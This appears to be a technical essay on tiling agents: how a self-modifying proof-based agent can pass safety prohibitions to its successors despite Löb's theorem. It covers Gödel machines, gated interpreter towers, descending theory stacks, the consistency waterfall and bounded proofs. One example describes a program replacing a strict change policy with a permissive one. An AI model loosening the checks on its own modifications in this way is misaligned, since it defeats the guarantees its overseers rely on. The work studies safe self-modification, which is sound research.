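The suggester-verifier design closely resembles the older Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and searches for proofs at the same time. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite gives higher utility than leaving its code as it is, it carries out the rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares describe this as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain unchanged.

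A machine that leaves its code as it is keeps searching and may find other rewrites later, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for whatever the search would turn up. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, provided its formal theory is consistent.

The same feature makes the target theorem very hard to prove. The machine has to show that the value of staying the same is not too high, but that value depends on which actions and rewrites the machine would approve later. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine's theory T cannot prove its own consistency. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the verifier would accept a proof for any action, and the suggester might happen to produce one for the best action of all. T cannot rule this out, so, by this argument, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying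 the same.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the verifier cannot prove any action strictly better than the fallback, and that their own proof therefore does not carry over to Gödel machines. The first conclusion seems too strong as a general claim, because Schmidhuber gives a case in which a Gödel machine can prove its target. Suppose that repeatedly pressing a lever earns the greatest possible reward, but the machine's initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof then shows that the machine should break off the set-up and start pressing. The proof does not depend on the consistency of the machine's theory, because even a machine with an inconsistent theory and extraordinary luck could not do better than to press the lever from now on.

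An agent whose fallback is "do nothing, now and for ever" avoids the problem, because the value of this fallback does not depend on any future proof. But the agent shuts down permanently the first time its suggester finds nothing. For a trolley, braking for one step and then letting the same agent try again would be much more useful, but that fallback leaves the agent in place, as a Gödel machine's does.

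For a prohibition, the agent can have the more useful fallback without this difficulty. Schmidhuber also considers a relaxed target theorem, in which the rewrite only has to be at least as good as staying the same. If every history without the forbidden event is worth 1, no option is worth more than 1, so a provably safe rewrite meets the relaxed target however lucky the present machine might get. This is even clearer for the one-step obligation, which doesn't compare the action with anything. The agent still needs the third premise, because if the rewrite installs another agent that acts on proofs, the parent has to show that the rewrite is safe.

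### A gate that checks changes to a language

Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build a self-modifying suggester-verifier agent in Botworld, a grid world in which robots can construct, inspect and reprogram one another. By 2017 they had a design and part of a proof that it was correct. They estimated that the agent would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on. One difficulty was that each of the suggester's proofs had to include many definitions, among them a copy of Botworld.

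*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a smaller system of this kind that does have machine-checked proofs. The paper is about programs that can inspect and change the language they are running in. Researchers built languages that allowed this in the 1980s, then largely retreated from them because a program that can change what its own instructions mean is very hard to reason about. Amin argues that these languages are worth another look now that proof checkers have become practical and language models can propose changes together with proofs.

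In Amin's terms, a proposer offers a change with evidence, and a gate admits the change only if the evidence shows that the change satisfies a local policy. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, and nobody has to trust it. If every admitted change satisfies the policy, a global guarantee should follow for the system.

The system in the main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, the interpreter that runs that one is at level 2, and so on. The level 1 interpreter includes the rule for applying an operation to its arguments, and a user's program can request a change to this rule.

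In the language Amin uses, the operation comes first, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2 and evaluates to 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no meaning at first, because 2 is not an operation. Someone then proposes a rule that multiplies everything together when a number comes first. With this rule, (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3, so the gate admits the rule.

The local policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, meaning that every call that worked under the old rule gives the same result under the new one. The multiplication rule satisfies this because it only affects calls that used to fail. Someone else proposes a wrapper that doubles every numeric result. The wrapper changes the results of calls that already worked, so no proof can show that it is a conservative extension, and the gate rejects it.

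The author's library *lean-emerald*, published under the name namin, has a gate that admits a change only if it matches an entry on a list of approved changes. The proof assistant Lean accepts an entry only with a proof. With the multiplication rule in place, (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) to 3. The gate rejects the doubling wrapper, so these results stay the same. If the gate accepted everything, the wrapper would change them to 48 and 6.

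The global guarantee is that the current rule is always a conservative extension of the original one. It is an inductive invariant. At the start, the current rule is the original rule, and every rule is a conservative extension of itself. Now suppose the current rule gives the same results as the original wherever the original worked, and the gate admits a new rule that gives the same results as the current one wherever the current one works. Then the new rule also agrees with the original wherever the original worked. (In *lean-emerald*, Lean checks a version of this invariant for every state the tower can reach.)

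Stated as a prohibition, the guarantee is that no call that worked at the start ever gives a different result. The fallback is to leave the rule as it is, which is safe because the current rule already satisfies the invariant. The gate never has to show that a change is better than waiting, so the tower avoids the Gödel machine's difficulty with its target theorem.

In Amin's tower, a program can change a gate only with permission from a higher level. The gate between levels 0 and 1 applies a policy stored at level 1. Replacing that policy is a change to level 1, so it must pass the gate between levels 1 and 2, which applies a policy stored at level 2. Replacing the level 2 policy requires going up another level. So no policy is ever used to decide whether it should itself be replaced.

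Under this arrangement, safety depends on whether the policies higher in the tower can be trusted. In another of Amin's libraries, *lean-grey*, one test starts with a policy that rejects every change. A program then goes up to level 1 and replaces that policy with one that accepts every change, chosen from a table of policies, and the multiplication rule is installed. That rule is harmless, but the same permissive policy also lets a program install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. The library's main theorem therefore assumes that every policy in the tower, and every policy that could replace one, admits only conservative extensions. Under this assumption, no program can break the guarantee or make the assumption false.

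The assumption comes from outside the tower. A level can verify changes to the level below but not to itself, and namin expects that no program running in the tower could verify the assumption for that tower, though the library does not yet contain a proof.

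## Must the parent trust its successor's proofs?

A parent can read its successor's code and see that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. If both agents use the same theory, the Löbian obstacle prevents the parent from concluding that an action is safe because the successor has proved it safe. An agent can still pass on a weaker condition, and people who already believe the theory can draw the stronger conclusion from outside.

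### The missing step

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start from a simple rule: an agent performs an action b only if it has a proof in T that performing b achieves the goal. In the tank example, let G be "the tank does not overflow", and let do(b) be "the successor performs b". A parent that is thinking of building such a successor would like to argue in T as follows:

1. If the successor performs b, then T proves that b keeps the tank from overflowing: do(b) → □(do(b) → G).
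2. If T proves this, then it is true: □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G).
3. So if the successor performs b, the tank does not overflow: do(b) → G.

The parent gets step 1 from the successor's code, and step 3 follows from the other two by elementary logic. Step 2 is an instance of the soundness schema. The parent cannot predict what the successor will do, so it needs an instance for every action the successor could perform.

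By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a given b only if it also proves do(b) → G, which is step 3. So the argument establishes nothing that T could not prove without it. This problem is most serious for bad actions. Let b be adding 3 units at level 9. T proves that this overflows the tank, so T can prove do(b) → G only by proving that the successor will not perform b, which is what the parent needed the argument to show.

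Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the expected-utility version, the same reasoning would require T to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy.

The obstacle arises even for very simple safety claims. T proves that 9 + 3 ≤ 10 is false, but if T were inconsistent, the successor could also find a proof in T that 9 + 3 ≤ 10. T cannot prove its own consistency, so a parent that reasons in T has to allow for a successor that checks every proof correctly and still overflows the tank.

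For its own actions, the parent can use any theorem it has already proved in T, such as 8 + 2 ≤ 10. The problem is with proofs that nobody has found yet, and a parent that wants a smarter successor cannot ask to see all of them in advance.

Löb's theorem itself has a short proof. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence L for which T proves

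L ↔ (□L → φ).

We reason inside T and suppose that L has a proof. Then □L → φ has a proof, because it follows from L. So does □L, because T can carry out the mechanical check of a proof. Together these give a proof of φ. So T proves □L → □φ, and with the assumption □φ → φ it proves □L → φ. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and from L and □L it proves φ.

### A descending stack of theories

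Adding step 2 to T as an axiom would not solve the parent's problem. Fallenstein and Soares consider a theory that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and contains the soundness schema for itself. One can write down such a theory, but it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. An agent that used it could approve its successor, but because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, the agent could also approve adding 3 units at level 9.

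An agent could perhaps trust its theory T without first proving it sound, as people trust their own reasoning. If it uses this trust to decide which successors to build, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, T together with the soundness schema for T. It can then approve successors that reason in T alone, but not successors that share its trust in T and use it in the same way.

The first repair repeats this move. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. A parent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because step 2 is now an axiom. The successor can approve an agent that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites an agent is left with T₀, which has no soundness schema for any theory in the stack, and the argument stops. (Fallenstein and Soares note that every Tₙ is consistent if one assumes ZFC and the existence of a strongly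 inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one.)

Keeping the same code counts as one of the seven rewrites, so an agent that reasons in T₇ cannot use this argument to justify continuing to reason in T₇. The boiler controller makes one decision a second, so it would use up its stack in seven seconds.

Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the countdown. An agent could reason in T_ω, a theory that combines all the Tₙ, and approve a successor at any finite level, say a billion, but the countdown would then start from a billion. Adding levels above T_ω does not prevent the countdown from ending, because the levels are ordinals and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

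Each generation also gets a weaker theory than its parent had, and it loses other theorems besides those about consistency. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. If we add the soundness schema for Peano Arithmetic, the general statement follows, because Peano Arithmetic proves each case and whatever it proves is true. A descending stack built on Peano Arithmetic would lose this theorem at its last step.

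### Formal and factual invariants

Let us go back to a single theory T. Suppose that every agent in charge of the tank contains the same verifier V, which now checks proofs in T instead of doing arithmetic. As before, V allows a new agent only if that agent also contains V in the right place. There are two conditions we might want to pass on:

- *Formal:* the installed agent contains V, and every action so far was either the fallback or had a proof of safety in T that V accepted.
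- *Factual:* every action so far was safe.

The parent can pass on the formal invariant by inspecting the successor's code. If the successor contains V in the right place, its next action will be either the fallback or an action with an accepted proof, and the agent it installs will contain V too. This argument is only about what a program does with certain texts. It never requires inferring that a statement is true because T proves it, so it does not need the soundness schema, and every generation can repeat it in the same theory.

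The factual invariant does need the schema, but the designers can apply it for the whole chain. By induction on the formal invariant, every action in the history is either the fallback, which they have already proved safe, or an action with a proof of safety in T. The designers believe that what T proves is true, so they conclude that every action is safe.

Fallenstein and Soares use this kind of argument to justify the suggester-verifier design, and they run into the obstacle when they ask the agent to repeat it for its successor. The designers reason in T₁ about agents that all reason in T₀. One extra level is enough for any number of generations because only the designers use it. In the descending stack, every agent draws the factual conclusion about its own successor, so each uses up a level.

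An agent whose rule is "install only what contains V" will pass the prohibition to its successor, but it cannot itself prove in T that doing so will keep the tank from overflowing. If it cared only about the water and could choose its own rule, it might have no provable reason to prefer this one.

A formal invariant can also be passed on without comparing the text of V. *Working through a small tiling result* considers a program that has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The program must be "good", meaning that every program in every chain of successors starting with it says yes to the chocolate.

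The natural design accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. To prove that a program of this design is good, T would have to prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every program Y, including one that refuses chocolate. This is the soundness schema again, which T cannot prove, so the program does not accept a copy of itself.

The post then changes what the program has to prove. Call a program good* if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor Y it accepts, T proves that Y is good*. The new design accepts Y if T proves that Y is good*. Is a program of the new design good*? It accepts the chocolate, so what remains to show is

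□good*(Y) → □good*(Y),

which is trivially true. The program can therefore prove that a copy of itself is good*, and it accepts the copy. It also accepts every successor that the original design would have accepted.

The definition of good* refers to itself, as the definition of a checked agent did, but here the self-reference is harmless because it is inside the □. A reader of the post observed that Löb's theorem implies all versions of good* are provably equivalent.

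Soundness matters again when we ask whether the successors accept the chocolate. If the first program is good*, it accepts the chocolate, and T proves that its successor is good*. To conclude that the successor is in fact good*, and so accepts the chocolate too, we have to trust that proof, then another for the next program, and so on. An outside observer who believes T is sound can trust the proofs for the whole chain, but a program that reasons in T cannot.

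Small changes to a definition like this can ruin it. Suppose we call an action acceptable if it is safe *or* T proves that it is acceptable:

acceptable(b) ↔ safe(b) ∨ □acceptable(b).

This makes □acceptable(b) → acceptable(b) provable for every b, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, including adding 3 units at level 9, even though the change looks only slightly more lenient than requiring safety. The definition of good* avoids this because a program must accept the chocolate whatever T proves, and only the requirement on the program's successor is about provability.

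### Tests that do not involve trust

The original V for the tank did only arithmetic. For that verifier, T proves an ordinary theorem about a short program:

if V accepts adding a units at level x, then x + a ≤ 10.

With this theorem, T proves the factual invariant for the whole chain without the soundness schema, and both the agents and the designers can carry out the proof.

Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, like the arithmetic, and it always finishes. The two differ in the theorem we need to get from "V accepts" to "the action is safe". For the arithmetic, this theorem is a fact about addition, while for a verifier that checks proofs in T, it is the soundness schema for T. Some cases fall in between. ZFC proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound, so if V accepted only proofs in Peano Arithmetic, ZFC could prove the factual invariant for the chain.

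A calculation is less flexible than a proof checker. The trolley's test assumes the original brakes. If a later agent fits better brakes, some higher speeds become safe, but the test will still reject them. A proof checker could accept a proof that mentions the new brakes. But if the designers can write a test that leaves the agents enough freedom, using it seems clearly better than relying on T's soundness.

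### Does a fixed check freeze the logic?

A reader who discussed Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper online suggested that a parent could require its successor to act only on proofs of safety in T, and to build only agents under the same restriction, which is more or less the formal solution. The objection was that the agents could then never improve their fundamental logic, so a chain of agents that is supposed to become smarter without limit would be stuck with the axioms its designers happened to choose.

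The agents can still improve a great deal. The suggester may search for proofs by any method, including guesswork, statistics or reasoning in a stronger theory, as long as the proof it submits is in T. The proof checker can improve too.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a real program that upgrades its own checker. Milawa starts as a small proof checker that accepts only elementary steps, then replaces itself with a series of more powerful checkers, the last of which can treat a long piece of rewriting as a single step. Each new checker comes with a proof that it accepts only formulas the original checker could have accepted, given a long enough proof.

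Davis gives a small example in *demo-extension.lisp*, a checker that accepts all the elementary rules plus one that swaps the two sides of an "or". The new rule is only a shortcut, and he proves that the extended checker is sound with respect to the core one. Moore explains more generally in *Milawa* that if the big prover reports a formula as proved, then a proof exists that the trusted checker could check, resource limits aside, though nobody has to write that proof out.

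This formal invariant relates one checker's verdicts to another's, not to the truth of the formulas. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound*, Davis and Myreen address truth using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700 lines of Lisp in its kernel implement that logic faithfully. They then combine this proof with a verification, down to the machine code, of the software that runs the Lisp, to prove that Milawa never reports a false statement as proved when it runs on that software.

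So a fixed logic does not mean a fixed checker. But the parent can approve a new checker only if it can prove that the new checker's extra rules are shortcuts, and this excludes some checkers that never leave T. *Working through a small tiling result* gives the example of a successor that accepts Y if T proves that *T proves* that Y is good*. To approve it, the parent would need

□□good*(Y) → □good*(Y),

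which is another instance of the soundness schema. *Working through a small tiling result* concedes that its design still does not give a program the ability to trust its own theory.

A successor that relies on axioms stronger than T is a harder case. Imagine a device that searches through all the proofs in T and floods the tank if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the device is harmless, but T cannot prove that it is. V would therefore reject the device in every generation, even though an agent that reasoned in T plus the soundness schema for T could prove it harmless in a few lines. Nobody would want to build such a device, but an agent of a new design that acts on proofs in T is similar, because its good behaviour also depends on what T does not prove.

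How much this matters depends on the proofs the agents will need. If T is ZFC, it already covers nearly all the mathematics that engineers use, and the safety of an ordinary pump or valve is unlikely to depend on anything stronger. A stable logic also has an advantage, because an agent that changed the mathematics it accepted with every upgrade would be very hard to vet. I think the objection is serious for agents meant to redesign their own reasoning without limit, but fairly mild for agents that control boilers.

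A more worrying possibility is that T is wrong. If T were inconsistent, every agent could still contain V, every action could still have an accepted proof, and the tank could overflow anyway. The formal invariant would pass on the mistake as reliably as the prohibition. The designers could reserve the right to replace T, as the higher levels of Amin's tower control the policies below them, but the agents' safety would then also depend on the designers choosing the replacement well. An agent that changes its theory on its own needs some reason to trust the new one, although for a prohibition, something weaker than the full soundness schema is enough.

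## Why is it enough for a prohibition that the successor's reasoning is consistent?

The soundness schema covers every sentence that the successor's theory T′ could prove, but to pass on a prohibition, a parent needs it only for sentences of one simple form. T′ cannot prove a false sentence of that form unless T′ is inconsistent, so it is enough for the parent to prove Con(T′). Gödel's second theorem still rules this out if T′ is the parent's own theory, but there is an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one consistent.

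### Prohibitions as statements about every number

A Π1 sentence has the form "for every number n, C(n)", where C is a condition that a program can check for any given n in finite time. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one example, because a program can check each even number by trying all the pairs. Another is Con(T), which amounts to "for every n, n does not code a proof of ⊥ in T".

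"The tank never overflows" is also a Π1 sentence if the world is computable and a program can tell from a state whether the tank has overflowed. The world is computable if some program can work out the state after t steps from the initial level, the first agent's code and t. The prohibition then becomes "for every t, the simulation of t steps ends with a level of at most 10". The world may involve chance if each step has finitely many possible results, because the program can go through all of them.

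Any violation of a safety property happens within finitely many steps, but for the prohibition to be a Π1 sentence, a machine must also be able to recognise the violation. The prohibition "never install a program that would run for ever" is a safety property, because once such a program is installed, nothing can undo the violation. But no general method can confirm that a program will run for ever, so an agent could violate the prohibition without any calculation ever showing it.

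Suppose the boiler's pressure is an exact real number that a simulation can only approximate, but as closely as we like. "The pressure never exceeds ten bar" is still Π1, because any excess shows up in a close enough approximation, but "The pressure always stays below ten bar" is not Π1 as it stands, because no approximation can show that the pressure has reached exactly ten bar.

### Why a consistent theory is right about prohibitions

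Suppose that T′ contains basic arithmetic and proves the Π1 sentence "for every n, C(n)", but the sentence is false. Then:

1. There is a particular number k for which C(k) fails.
2. Checking C(k) is a finite calculation, and T′ contains enough arithmetic to carry it out line by line. So T′ proves that C(k) fails.
3. T′ also proves that C(n) holds for every n, and therefore that C(k) holds.

So T′ is inconsistent. It follows that if T′ is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true.

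For example, suppose T′ proves that the tank never overflows, but the level reaches 12 at step 40. Someone could write out the simulation of those 40 steps as a proof in T′ that the level at step 40 is 12, and T′ would then prove a contradiction.

A parent that reasons in T can carry out the same argument. Writing □′φ for "T′ proves φ", T proves

Con(T′) → (□′φ → φ)

for every Π1 sentence φ. The converse also holds, because 0 = 1 counts as a Π1 sentence, and soundness for that one sentence is just Con(T′). Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, recall that elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than Peano Arithmetic, already proves that consistency and soundness for Π1 sentences are equivalent.

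A consistent theory can still prove false sentences that are not Π1. An earlier example was Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. This false axiom states that some number codes a proof of a contradiction. Refuting it would require checking every number, so the theory can include it and remain consistent. Every Π1 sentence the theory proves is still true, so an agent that used it would keep its prohibitions as reliably as an agent with a true theory.

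Two agents cannot avoid Gödel's theorem by proving each other's theories consistent, even though agents A and B in the tank example could each be checked because the other was. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, explain that no loop of consistent theories works, whatever its length. Suppose T proves Con(T′) and T′ proves Con(T). Then T proves that T′ proves Con(T). Since Con(T) is a Π1 sentence and T proves T′ consistent, T also proves Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out if T is consistent. A chain of agents that each prove their successor's theory consistent must therefore never return to an earlier theory.

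### A sequence of theories with no end

One might try to define a suitable sequence directly. Write PA for Peano Arithmetic, and let

Sₙ = PA + Con(Sₙ₊₁).

Each theory Sₙ is defined in terms of the next, Sₙ₊₁, and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that an equation of this kind has only one solution, up to equivalence of theories. The solution here is useless because every theory in it is inconsistent. If every Sₙ is inconsistent, PA can refute Con(Sₙ₊₁), so adding that sentence to PA gives an inconsistent theory, as the equation requires. The inconsistent theories are therefore a solution and, by the uniqueness result, the only one. Stiennon gives this argument for the naive waterfall, a version that uses the soundness schema in place of consistency.

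Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids the problem by adding a condition that is true for every n, although PA cannot prove that it is. The note describes work with Paul Christiano at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI safety, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it among the results. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let

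Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

This sequence is called the consistency waterfall. If ZFC is consistent, each theory in the sequence proves that the next one is consistent. For example, 7 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. This can be checked mechanically, so PA proves ψ(7). ψ(7) and the extra axiom of T₇ together imply Con(T₈). The same argument works for every other number.

The proof that T₀ is consistent begins by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of a contradiction, and we let n be the smallest. Since ψ(n) is false and PA can check this, the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing, and Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. One place earlier, ψ(n − 1) is true and PA can check this too, so Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA). The theory before that is equivalent to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories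 are consistent. So ZFC proves ¬Con(ZFC) → Con(T₀), which is equivalent to

¬Con(T₀) → Con(ZFC).

We now reason outside ZFC. If T₀ were inconsistent, there would be a proof of a contradiction in T₀, and this proof could be checked in ZFC. ZFC would then prove ¬Con(T₀) and, by the statement above, Con(ZFC). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.

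T₀ is consistent and proves the Π1 sentence Con(T₁), so Con(T₁) is true and T₁ is consistent. T₁ in turn proves Con(T₂), so T₂ is consistent by the same argument, and so on for the later theories.

The theories are also sound. The only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is that if ψ(n) holds, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and we have just seen that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The construction does not require ZFC. Fallenstein remarks that ψ(n) could instead be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀ itself. The proof then needs only the consistency of PA, of PA + Con(PA), and of the further theories one gets by repeating this step.

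### Why Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it for every n at once

The waterfall resembles the descending stack of theories, except that PA cannot decide whether it ends. It would end only if ZFC contained a contradiction. In that case it would stop at the number that codes the contradiction, and the agents would eventually run out of theories.

For any particular n, PA can prove that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). To prove this for all n in the same way, PA would have to prove Con(ZFC), the statement that no number codes a contradiction in ZFC, which it cannot do.

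No other proof in PA is possible either. Fallenstein mentions that this follows from an argument based on Löb's theorem, which can go as follows. Suppose PA proved that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Let A be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". We reason in PA and suppose that PA proves A. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ also proves A. Every Tₙ therefore proves both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, and A holds. Therefore PA proves □A → A, where □ stands for provability in PA. By Löb's theorem PA proves A, but A is false.

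Logicians already knew this happens for other sequences. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that it could, even with sound theories, but that for any such sequence, PA cannot prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

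This does not stop any of the agents, since agent n only has to prove Con(Tₙ₊₁). The designers want to know that the whole chain is safe, and they can prove this in PA with the single extra axiom Con(ZFC).

### "Do not destroy the world"

Let agent n reason in Tₙ and install a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁. The step that the parent could not prove with a single theory now becomes

□ₙ₊₁(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G),

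where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), it also proves this sentence, provided that do(b) → G is Π1. The parent can therefore conclude that whatever the successor does on the basis of a proof is safe. The successor can draw the same conclusion about an agent that reasons in Tₙ₊₂, and so on without end.

For the goal "do not destroy the world", Fallenstein gives two conditions for do(b) → G to be Π1. First, "the world is not destroyed before time t" must be a Δ0 formula, an arithmetical condition that a program can check by going through a limited number of cases. This holds, for example, if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t. Second, "the successor performs b" must also be a Δ0 formula. Someone still has to define "destroyed" precisely enough for a program to check, and the construction does not make that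 easier.

The condition on actions rules out an action b such as "wait for ever", because no finite check can confirm that the successor is doing this. The successor might wait for ever while something else destroys the world, and Tₙ₊₁ could remain consistent even though it proves that this never happens. A finite check can confirm an action such as "open the valve now".

### What the waterfall costs

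Each theory in the waterfall is strictly weaker than the one before. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because Tₙ₊₁ adds only one axiom to PA, a Π1 sentence, and Tₙ can infer that the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true. But Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove.

The loss is limited because every theory in the sequence contains all of PA. The agents don't lose the general theorem about the hydra game because they never had it, since adding true Π1 sentences to PA is not enough to prove it. Designers who want agents with stronger mathematics could build the waterfall on ZFC instead, with ψ(n) referring to a theory such as ZFC plus the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. If that larger theory is consistent, the same proof works and the agents keep all of ZFC.

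Fallenstein argues that the theories eventually stop getting weaker, as measured by their proof-theoretic ordinals. A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is roughly the length of the induction needed to prove the theory consistent. On any sensible definition, this ordinal cannot rise from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does. It also cannot fall infinitely often, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. So from some point on, all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that the ordinal is the same from the start, and equal to that of PA.

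*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021) describes several conflicting definitions of this ordinal, though they often agree in important cases. Perhaps the most common one uses the orderings that a theory can prove to be well-founded, meaning that they have no infinite descending sequence. Walsh notes that adding true statements from a class that includes all of arithmetic does not change this ordinal. The conjecture is therefore correct if we apply this definition to a version of PA that can express statements about sets, because every axiom that the waterfall adds is a true arithmetical statement.

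This also makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. The ordinal stays the same because it doesn't depend on statements such as Con(Tₙ₊₁), and those are the statements the agents lose.

A more practical drawback is that every generation has to change its theory. An agent that reasons in Tₙ cannot approve an exact copy of itself, so even a boiler controller whose code needs no other change has to raise its index by one each second. This is a tiny edit, and the rule "use the next theory in the sequence" is the same for every generation. But a controller can't restore an exact backup from a minute earlier, because it would have to prove that an earlier theory in the sequence is consistent, which would create one of the impossible loops. It could restore the rest of the backup's code with a new index.

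### Why not always use T₀?

In an online discussion of the workshop's results, a commenter objected that a computable sequence of theories could never be useful, because one can always collapse it into a single theory. Fallenstein agreed that T₀ contains all the others. But if that were a reason not to use T₁, nobody should use T₀ either, since T₀ + Con(T₀) is stronger than T₀, and the same argument would rule out every sound theory, including PA. Fallenstein added that the sequence is useful because an agent that uses T₀ can build one that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀.

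The reply seems right for an agent that has to prove its successor safe before building it. But an agent that only passes on the formal invariant, by installing successors that contain the verifier V, does not need this proof and could use T₀ forever without losing any theorems. The waterfall is worth its drawbacks only if the agents themselves have to conclude that the tank will not overflow.

### Proofs of limited length

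So far, the successor's verifier V accepts proofs of any length. A real machine can't read a proof that is too long to store, so suppose V rejects every proof of more than N symbols. The parent then no longer needs Con(T′), because a contradiction that takes more than N symbols to prove does no harm.

Let Con(T, M) be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in T has M symbols or fewer. Logicians call this a finite consistency statement, and Pavel Pudlák has studied how long its proofs must be. M has to be somewhat larger than N, because our derivation of a contradiction from a false prohibition includes both the successor's proof and the calculation that refutes it. If the successor has proved that the tank never overflows, and it overflows at step k, the calculation has to simulate k steps. So for any fixed M, Con(T, M) rules out an overflow only within the number of steps that can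 be simulated in the remaining M − N symbols. For a one-step obligation such as "adding 2 units at level 8 leaves the level at 10 or below", the calculation is short, so M can be only slightly larger than N, and induction covers the later steps.

T can prove Con(T, M) for a particular M despite Gödel's theorem, because only finitely many texts are within the length limit M and T can check them all. So parent and successor can use the same theory, without the waterfall. *proving peano arithmetic partially consistent* (2017) points out that a limit of a million bits would cover every proof that most people will ever write or read. But the time needed to check every text grows exponentially with the limit, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of a thousand bits.

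According to Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), Pudlák found much shorter proofs of Con(T, M) in T for finite and sufficiently strong theories. Their length is only polynomial in M, where one might suspect it had to be exponential, and a machine can construct them in polynomial time. These proofs reason about truth instead of listing texts. A proof of M symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those formulas even though it can't define truth for all formulas at once. T can then show that the axioms are true and that each rule of inference leads from true formulas to true ones. This makes "every line so far is true" an inductive invariant of the proof, so no line is a contradiction.

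It is less clear whether a chain of agents can keep the same length limit forever. If the parent's proofs may also have at most N symbols, its proof of Con(T, M) must fit into N symbols, although M is larger than N. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites a lower bound by Pudlák of M/(log M)² for the length of such a proof. This is less than M, so it does not by itself rule out a constant limit. But if the proof took M² symbols, for example, an agent limited to 10¹² symbols could approve only a successor limited to about a million, and that successor could approve only one limited to about a thousand. Giving every agent Con(T, M) as an axiom would not obviously help, because a short proof that uses the axiom may need more than M symbols when written out in T without it.

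A limit on proof length might also ease the worry that the agents' logic is frozen. If a stronger theory is in fact consistent, then for any particular M, T can prove that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in M symbols or fewer, again by checking every text. So in principle a parent could approve a successor with stronger axioms, as long as the successor reads only short proofs. But the parent's proof might be impossibly long. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, report Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for T + Con(T).

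*Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes the question as wide open for stronger theories in general, but gives some exceptions. One involves slow consistency, a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. PA has polynomial proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA plus slow consistency, so a parent that reasons in PA could approve at least this small step to a stronger theory without checking every text.

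## Why does the same argument fail for a goal that must eventually be reached?

Suppose a chain of agents has one goal, which is for one of them to press a certain button someday, no matter when. At each step, the agent in charge can press the button or wait and leave an exact copy of itself in the same situation. Fallenstein and Soares describe how such an agent might reason. If it waits, its successor will either press the button or have found an argument that a later agent will. Some agent presses the button either way, so waiting does no harm.

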